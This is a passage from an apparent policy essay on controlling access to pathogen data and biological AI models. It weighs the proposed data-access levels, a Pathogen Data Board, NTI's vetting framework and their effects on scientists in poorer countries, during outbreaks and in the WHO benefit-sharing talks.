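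Other evidence suggests that models can compensate for missing training data. Leaving whole groups of protein folds out of the training data for OpenFold, a rebuilt version of AlphaFold 2, had a limited effect on its predictions. The physics of folding is the same in every organism, so a model can presumably learn much of it from whatever proteins remain in the data. How a virus spreads between people depends on much more than the shapes of its proteins, so the OpenFold result is a stronger argument against restricting the protein structures in BDL-1 than against restricting functional data. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025) reports that some experts have broader doubts about restricting data, noting that design methods often rely on unrelated or widely accessible data.

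Some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, which is a more serious problem for the top levels. Bloomfield and colleagues give functional data the strictest controls because they think cells and whole organisms are too complex for a model to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. They acknowledge these models, and say that the levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequences.

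In the tests of ESM3, Evo 2 and ESM-2, the developers removed sequences from the training data. Sequences belong to BDL-1, so the best evidence supports the level with the lightest controls. The case for the strictest controls depends on a comparison that none of these studies made, between models trained with and without functional data. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* favours the policy but acknowledges that nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm that it would buy time.

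The National Academies went further and argued that risky data are hard to define. They thought it infeasible to identify in advance which data to exclude so that a model couldn't predict increased virulence, for example, but could still predict that a viral vaccine is harmless. Developers would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would be impractical and would probably hinder research. Access levels avoid part of this problem because approved researchers could still train on everything. But someone still has to decide which data belong in each level, and BDL-1 alone covers a very large amount of data.

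### Rules for new data only

The proposed rules would apply only to newly created data, and governments would lift them for any pathogen causing a major ongoing outbreak. Existing data would stay public, and there is a lot of it. One US archive holds more than 50 petabytes of raw genetic sequences, and Epoch AI found that 46% of biological models share their training data.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept this limit because they aim to govern the most concerning datasets before AI developers can get them, and they expect the collection of detailed pathogen data to advance rapidly. Focusing on new data is reasonable for functional data, because so much of what a dangerous model would need may not exist yet. It is unlikely to work well for virus genomes, because an enormous number are already public and a few more years of sequencing would only add to them. The controls would therefore probably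 have the most effect at the levels where the evidence for them is weakest.

In the United States, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would specify which virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data belong at each level. A project's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would examine the more concerning types of experiment. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body.

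Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules because, under earlier US policy, scientists had to judge whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, and they could disagree. The draft definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 also use "reasonably anticipated", so the Board would face much of the same problem. Classifying data in advance would be especially difficult at BDL-4, since part of that level covers variants shown to be more dangerous than natural ones, and nobody can be sure of that before the experiment.

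The deadlines and appeals are meant to avoid problems seen at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH committees can take months to decide who may use certain human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are very hard to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues also think that an agency should not police research it pays for, so they want a separate board. The board would cover private labs as well as publicly funded ones, unlike the NIH biosafety guidelines, which bind only institutions that accept NIH grants.

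An obvious objection is that trusted research environments are expensive to run, and these would need enough secure computing power to train AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform that small labs could use, with usage fees to support its operation. They do not estimate what the platform would cost.

They also concede that the system will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Otherwise a lab could do the restricted work in a country with looser rules and publish the data. They answer that no country benefits from the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, and that governments have cooperated before, on biological weapons and on the Human Genome Project. The genome project is an odd precedent, because its members agreed to release their data quickly, whereas governments would now have to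 agree to withhold some. A shared interest in preventing pandemics may also be too weak to stop a country from undercutting the rules if its scientists or companies would gain from it.

### What governments have done

If Congress is slow, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that NIH, or similar agencies abroad, issue the first rules. NIH did this for research on human subjects and for genetic engineering before legislatures acted. Agency rules would be quicker than a new law but would not cover many private labs. As of December 2026, neither Congress nor NIH appears to have adopted the levels.

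American policy has focused more on producing and using biological data than on restricting them. Axios reported that the Trump administration's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, from a US commission on biotechnology, stresses the importance of such data for unlocking AI's potential. The National Academies urged federal agencies to fund public datasets for AI. Bloomfield and colleagues could accept most of this, since nearly all the data would be BDL-0, and they suggest that common classification standards might make the data better for training.

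The two aims are harder to reconcile for functional data on pathogens, which are both dangerous and valuable for defence. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026), includes the governance of biological data among its measures for prevention and elsewhere discusses functional data as a means of building resilience. A government that adopted both ideas would be paying for some of the measurements that a Pathogen Data Board would then have to restrict access to.

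## Would the checks shut out scientists in poorer countries?

In their 2023 report for NTI, Carter and colleagues warned that restrictions could fall hardest on researchers in low-income countries. Hosts may trust only institutions they have heard of, and meeting their conditions costs money. Most of the people who run the models and write the rules live in rich countries. Approval could take too long in an outbreak. Countries that send virus samples abroad may also not get to use the tools that foreign labs build from them.

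Carter and Butchello answer the objection most directly, because one of their framework's two principles is to balance security with equitable access. Bloomfield and colleagues say delay and expense would burden scientists in general and suggest remedies, but they do not mention poorer countries. Feldman and colleagues accept "some access friction" to prevent misuse, and expect it to be slight because researchers already need their institution's approval for laboratory work and grants.

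### What critics have said

Some African researchers want more oversight of AI in biology. In *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*, Masisi, Atsama Amougou and colleagues (2026) worry that unregulated AI tools could reach small groups with bad intentions, and they find that African biosafety bodies inspect physical laboratories but have no way to audit design software. They also want African participation in setting standards, attention to "digital colonialism", and fair access to the technology. They list dependence on foreign digital infrastructure among the conditions that let technology advance faster than oversight. Managed access could deepen that dependence, because a foreign host would control the model.

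The sharpest complaints about restricted access come from outside biology. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) discusses Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic released only to a selected group of organisations. The group consisted of American technology firms, allied governments and European standards bodies, and the paper points out that "No African entity is inside it". It stresses that a private American company made this decision and that no policy adopted in Addis Ababa, Nairobi or Pretoria could change it. It also warns that once similar models spread, attackers will benefit before poorly funded defenders do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which covers AI governance in general, warns against building verification systems "that the Global South can use but cannot govern".

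Published criticism from Asia and Latin America about access to biological models is harder to find. Governments there have made related demands mainly in the World Health Organization's talks on sharing pathogens.

### A new lab applies for a model

Carter and Butchello concede that the usual ways of judging a user's legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, long-standing institutions over those at newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Their main remedy is to let hosts accept several kinds of evidence.

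Suppose a virologist has just opened a private lab in Uganda. She has no publications and uses an ordinary webmail address. She wants to download the gene-therapy model described earlier, which has a risk rating of 3, and retrain it on immunity measurements from local patients.

Her email address or phone number is enough for the automatic check. She can't use an institutional email address to prove her affiliation, but the host may accept membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation instead. Since the host has never heard of her lab, it would also look for a website or other public information. She can confirm her identity on a video call or with government ID.

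She then has to show that she belongs to the scientific community. She has no papers, and a new ORCID record would be almost empty. Attending a conference would help, as would public information showing that her lab has a relevant mission. If she has neither, the host can again accept a reasonable explanation. She would also take a training module if one exists.

Nothing in the framework excludes her, but she may have to persuade a stranger twice, while a researcher at a famous university would just send an email address and a list of papers. Carter and Butchello say that these decisions ultimately depend on the "good-faith judgments" of the people making them. They set no deadline and provide no appeal. Even a fair-minded host has a reason to refuse doubtful cases, because turning away an honest scientist does the host almost no harm, while admitting a dangerous one could be a disaster.

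One of their interviewees wanted a person, not only an automated system, to assess applications. That would help the virologist, since software is unlikely to judge her explanation well. But reviewers take time and may share the common prejudices about unfamiliar institutions. Carter and Butchello also want platforms to use "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria", which is hard to do when so much is left to reviewers' judgement. A published list of acceptable substitutes, such as a letter from a health ministry or national academy, might allow some flexibility while keeping decisions fairly consistent.

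She would have more trouble under Feldman and colleagues' scheme, where she would apply through her institution. They suggest that hosts might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research, a record of compliance or an existing relationship with the host. A new Ugandan lab may have none of these. It could ask an established institution to sponsor it, or pay an outside organisation to vouch for it if such a service existed. Hosts would consult the US government's lists of banned people and organisations.

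Existing systems can be stricter than NTI's proposal. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires an institutional email address, so the virologist could not register. Carter and Butchello cite it as a precedent, along with UK Biobank and DNA manufacturers' customer checks, but they give no refusal rates for any of the three. Bloomfield and colleagues don't say whether NIH's slow decisions on human genetic data take even longer for foreign applicants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that hardly any biological models have safeguards, so there is little experience with them to learn from.

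The objection is therefore plausible, but the size of the problem is unknown. Hosts could easily show how large it is by publishing how many people apply from each country, how many they refuse and how long decisions take. Neither framework calls for hosts to publish these figures.

### What an API gives a poorer lab

The virologist's easiest option is to use the model through an API. For a level 3 model, she would have to pass only the contact and affiliation checks. Carter and Butchello call APIs "an important means of achieving truly equitable access". A downloaded model is little use to someone who lacks the computers to run it or the training to set it up, and an API can remove both obstacles. Several of their interviewees pointed to Galaxy, a platform that makes bioinformatics software available this way.

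This works well for a biologist who wants a few designs to test, but less well for the virologist, who wants to retrain the model. Some APIs allow retraining, but she would have to send her patients' measurements to a server that is probably abroad. According to Masisi and colleagues, Uganda is one of several African countries whose data protection laws govern the transfer of personal information. She might therefore need legal advice before she could start.

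A scientist in a poorer country who uses a model through an API cannot keep it. The host might change the model, run out of money or stop serving her country halfway through her project. An API is safer than a download because the host can withdraw the model, so no API can offer both full security and full independence. A country whose scientists only send queries to foreign servers will also find it harder to learn to build such models.

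A well-funded lab that is refused access to a model can often afford to build its own, but a poorer lab may lack the money or the engineers. Managed access is therefore most effective at stopping scientists with few resources, whether they are honest or malicious.

The proposals do little to make access affordable. One participant in NTI's project stressed free or cheap access for all legitimate users. But Carter and Butchello recommend that funders subsidise developers' hosting, with no promise that users would pay less. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest usage fees for their shared data platform but do not propose lower fees for poorer countries, where labs could be unable to afford a charge that an American lab would barely notice.

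If other countries adopted similar rules for data, as Bloomfield and colleagues want, labs there that produce pathogen data would have costs too. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, which is about DNA synthesis, warns that identical requirements everywhere "could overburden lower-capacity institutions" and favours phasing them in as countries develop the capacity. That would be fairer, but data published in a country that hadn't yet phased in the full rules would be available everywhere. That gap would remain unless somebody paid for poorer countries to comply sooner.

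### Who writes the rules

Very few of the people who have shaped the proposals work in poorer countries. Of the 186 scientists who had signed *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* by April 2025, 155 listed the United States or a European country first in their affiliation. Six were in China, three in Latin America, and none in Africa or South Asia. UW Medicine said the early signatories came from more than 20 countries, which could be true even if almost none came from poor ones. The separate list of supporters includes five people based in African countries, most of them from public health bodies such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention.

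Carter and Butchello name 30 of the people who contributed to their framework, all 30 at organisations based in North America or Europe. Protein design is concentrated in those places, so the list doesn't prove that anyone was shut out. Still, the people most likely to have trouble with the checks had little part in writing them, and better representation would probably have produced more specific alternatives than "a reasonable explanation".

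Location alone can make a host ineligible. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to businesses in the United States for the model's first five months, so labs elsewhere could not apply, however well qualified they were.

CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine may become the best test of whether a host can do better. *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, by Carter and Olsen, describes a planned AI platform to support vaccine development from pathogen surveillance to regulatory submission. Vaccine manufacturers, researchers and public health officials around the world would use it, with stricter checks for riskier data and tools. Carter also led the work on NTI's framework, so the two plans are not independent.

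CEPI and WHO's African office held a workshop in Nairobi on 3 and 4 March 2026 on this and other AI tools for pandemics. Participants wanted decisions about trusted users to take account of local context and to be overseen by representative, transparent and trusted bodies. CEPI wants "clear, objective criteria" set in advance. It will need some of both, but has not yet published a way to combine them. Carter and Olsen also expect users of the platform's full range of data and tools to have a close relationship with CEPI and its partners, including legal agreements. That would favour institutions that already work with them.

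CEPI has a stronger reason than most hosts to admit unfamiliar users. A university lab loses little by turning down a health ministry it has never dealt with, but CEPI's platform would fail at its main purpose if officials in a country with an outbreak couldn't use it. Technical development of the platform is only beginning, so nobody can yet judge how CEPI will treat applicants.

### Approval during an outbreak

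Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their controls on data about any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak". This is the clearest answer anyone gives to the worry about delay, but it covers only data, not models. It may also come too late for a local lab with a handful of unexplained cases, which needs help before the outbreak is significant. Under the American version of the plan, officials in Washington would presumably decide when an outbreak met that standard. It is also unclear whether the exemption would cover data on related viruses, which scientists might want for comparison in the first days.

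Releasing the data publicly during an outbreak would also weaken security, because people could keep copies and officials could not effectively restore the controls afterward. Vetting public health laboratories in advance would avoid much of the delay without a public release.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose a guaranteed deadline for decisions on ordinary requests but don't say how many days it should be. Carter and Butchello stress that legitimate users need access to tools for pandemic response but don't include a faster procedure for emergencies.

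One proposed security measure could make access harder for scientists in poorer countries. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that data providers monitor for "geographical anomalies", such as a user who logs in from an unexpected country. This is a sensible way to catch stolen accounts, but an outbreak could bring many new users and large downloads from a country that had rarely used the database, and the software might flag this as an attack. They acknowledge that nobody has the good records of normal activity needed to avoid false alarms. A flag should therefore lead to a quick call to the user, not an automatic block.

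### Countries that supply the pathogens

Governments are still arguing over what a country should receive in return for sharing a dangerous pathogen. The WHO pandemic agreement leaves the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), which would set up a system for sharing pathogens and their genetic sequences quickly and for fair access to the resulting products.

The annex is unfinished, and on 22 May 2026 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states make decisions, gave the negotiators another year (Buder 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). In July the Africa Group and the European Union presented rival models. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, recognised sequence databases and legally binding contracts. They differ over where to keep pathogen samples and data, on what conditions to share them, and when a user owes something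 in return.

The contracts are a major part of the dispute. Negotiators disagree over whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms from which WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September talks raised the subject. A few days earlier, the EU negotiator Americo Zampetti had warned that "ideological polarisation" over pathogen access could derail the agreement (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*).

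In June, a joint appeal from Geneva and Brasília, published by allAfrica as *Open Letter to Leaders of G7, G20, Brics and All Nations* (2026), urged governments to finish the negotiations. The September session ended without consensus on laboratories, databases or the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. But delegates saw the positions moving closer, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia. After another round in November, member states said they still aimed to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

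Even a completed annex might not settle who can use AI models. WHO's description of the products to be shared mentions vaccines, diagnostics and therapeutics, but not models trained on the sequences. A country could supply a virus and receive vaccine doses, yet its scientists could still be denied the model that helped design the vaccine. Neither NTI's framework nor the data levels would give countries that supply samples any special claim to access. Hosts could at least accept a record of contributing samples or sequences as evidence that a lab is legitimate.

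James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group that works on access to medicines, doubts that poorer countries should trade access to pathogens for benefits. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that companies can often get the same pathogen elsewhere, and that tying access to benefits hinders the scientific collaboration that speeds up vaccine development. He would have governments impose obligations when they authorise or buy the resulting products. That seems more practical for vaccines, but it would do little for access to a model, because a company can use a model in its own research without selling it.

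### Who would suffer most from an engineered pandemic

Supporters of controls can reply that poorer countries have the most to lose without them. NTI's *Risky Business* argues that gaps in health care and biosecurity make many countries in the Global South particularly vulnerable to natural and man-made biological threats. Of the 141 countries it examined, only 27% had a national AI strategy, and none of the strategies dealt with biosecurity. It advises governments in the Global South to press for strong regulation in the richer countries that develop most of the models, while making sure the rules do not hold back health care or pandemic preparedness.

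The argument is serious, and Masisi and colleagues share much of the concern behind it. A scientist in Kampala has as much reason as one in Boston to want dangerous models kept from people who would misuse them. But weak health systems also make tools for developing vaccines and tests more valuable, and natural outbreaks are certain, while an AI-designed pandemic is still a forecast. For poorer countries, the case for controlling the few most dangerous models is therefore strong, but the case for checks is weaker for models such as the gene-therapy model, which is unlikely to work for other viruses.
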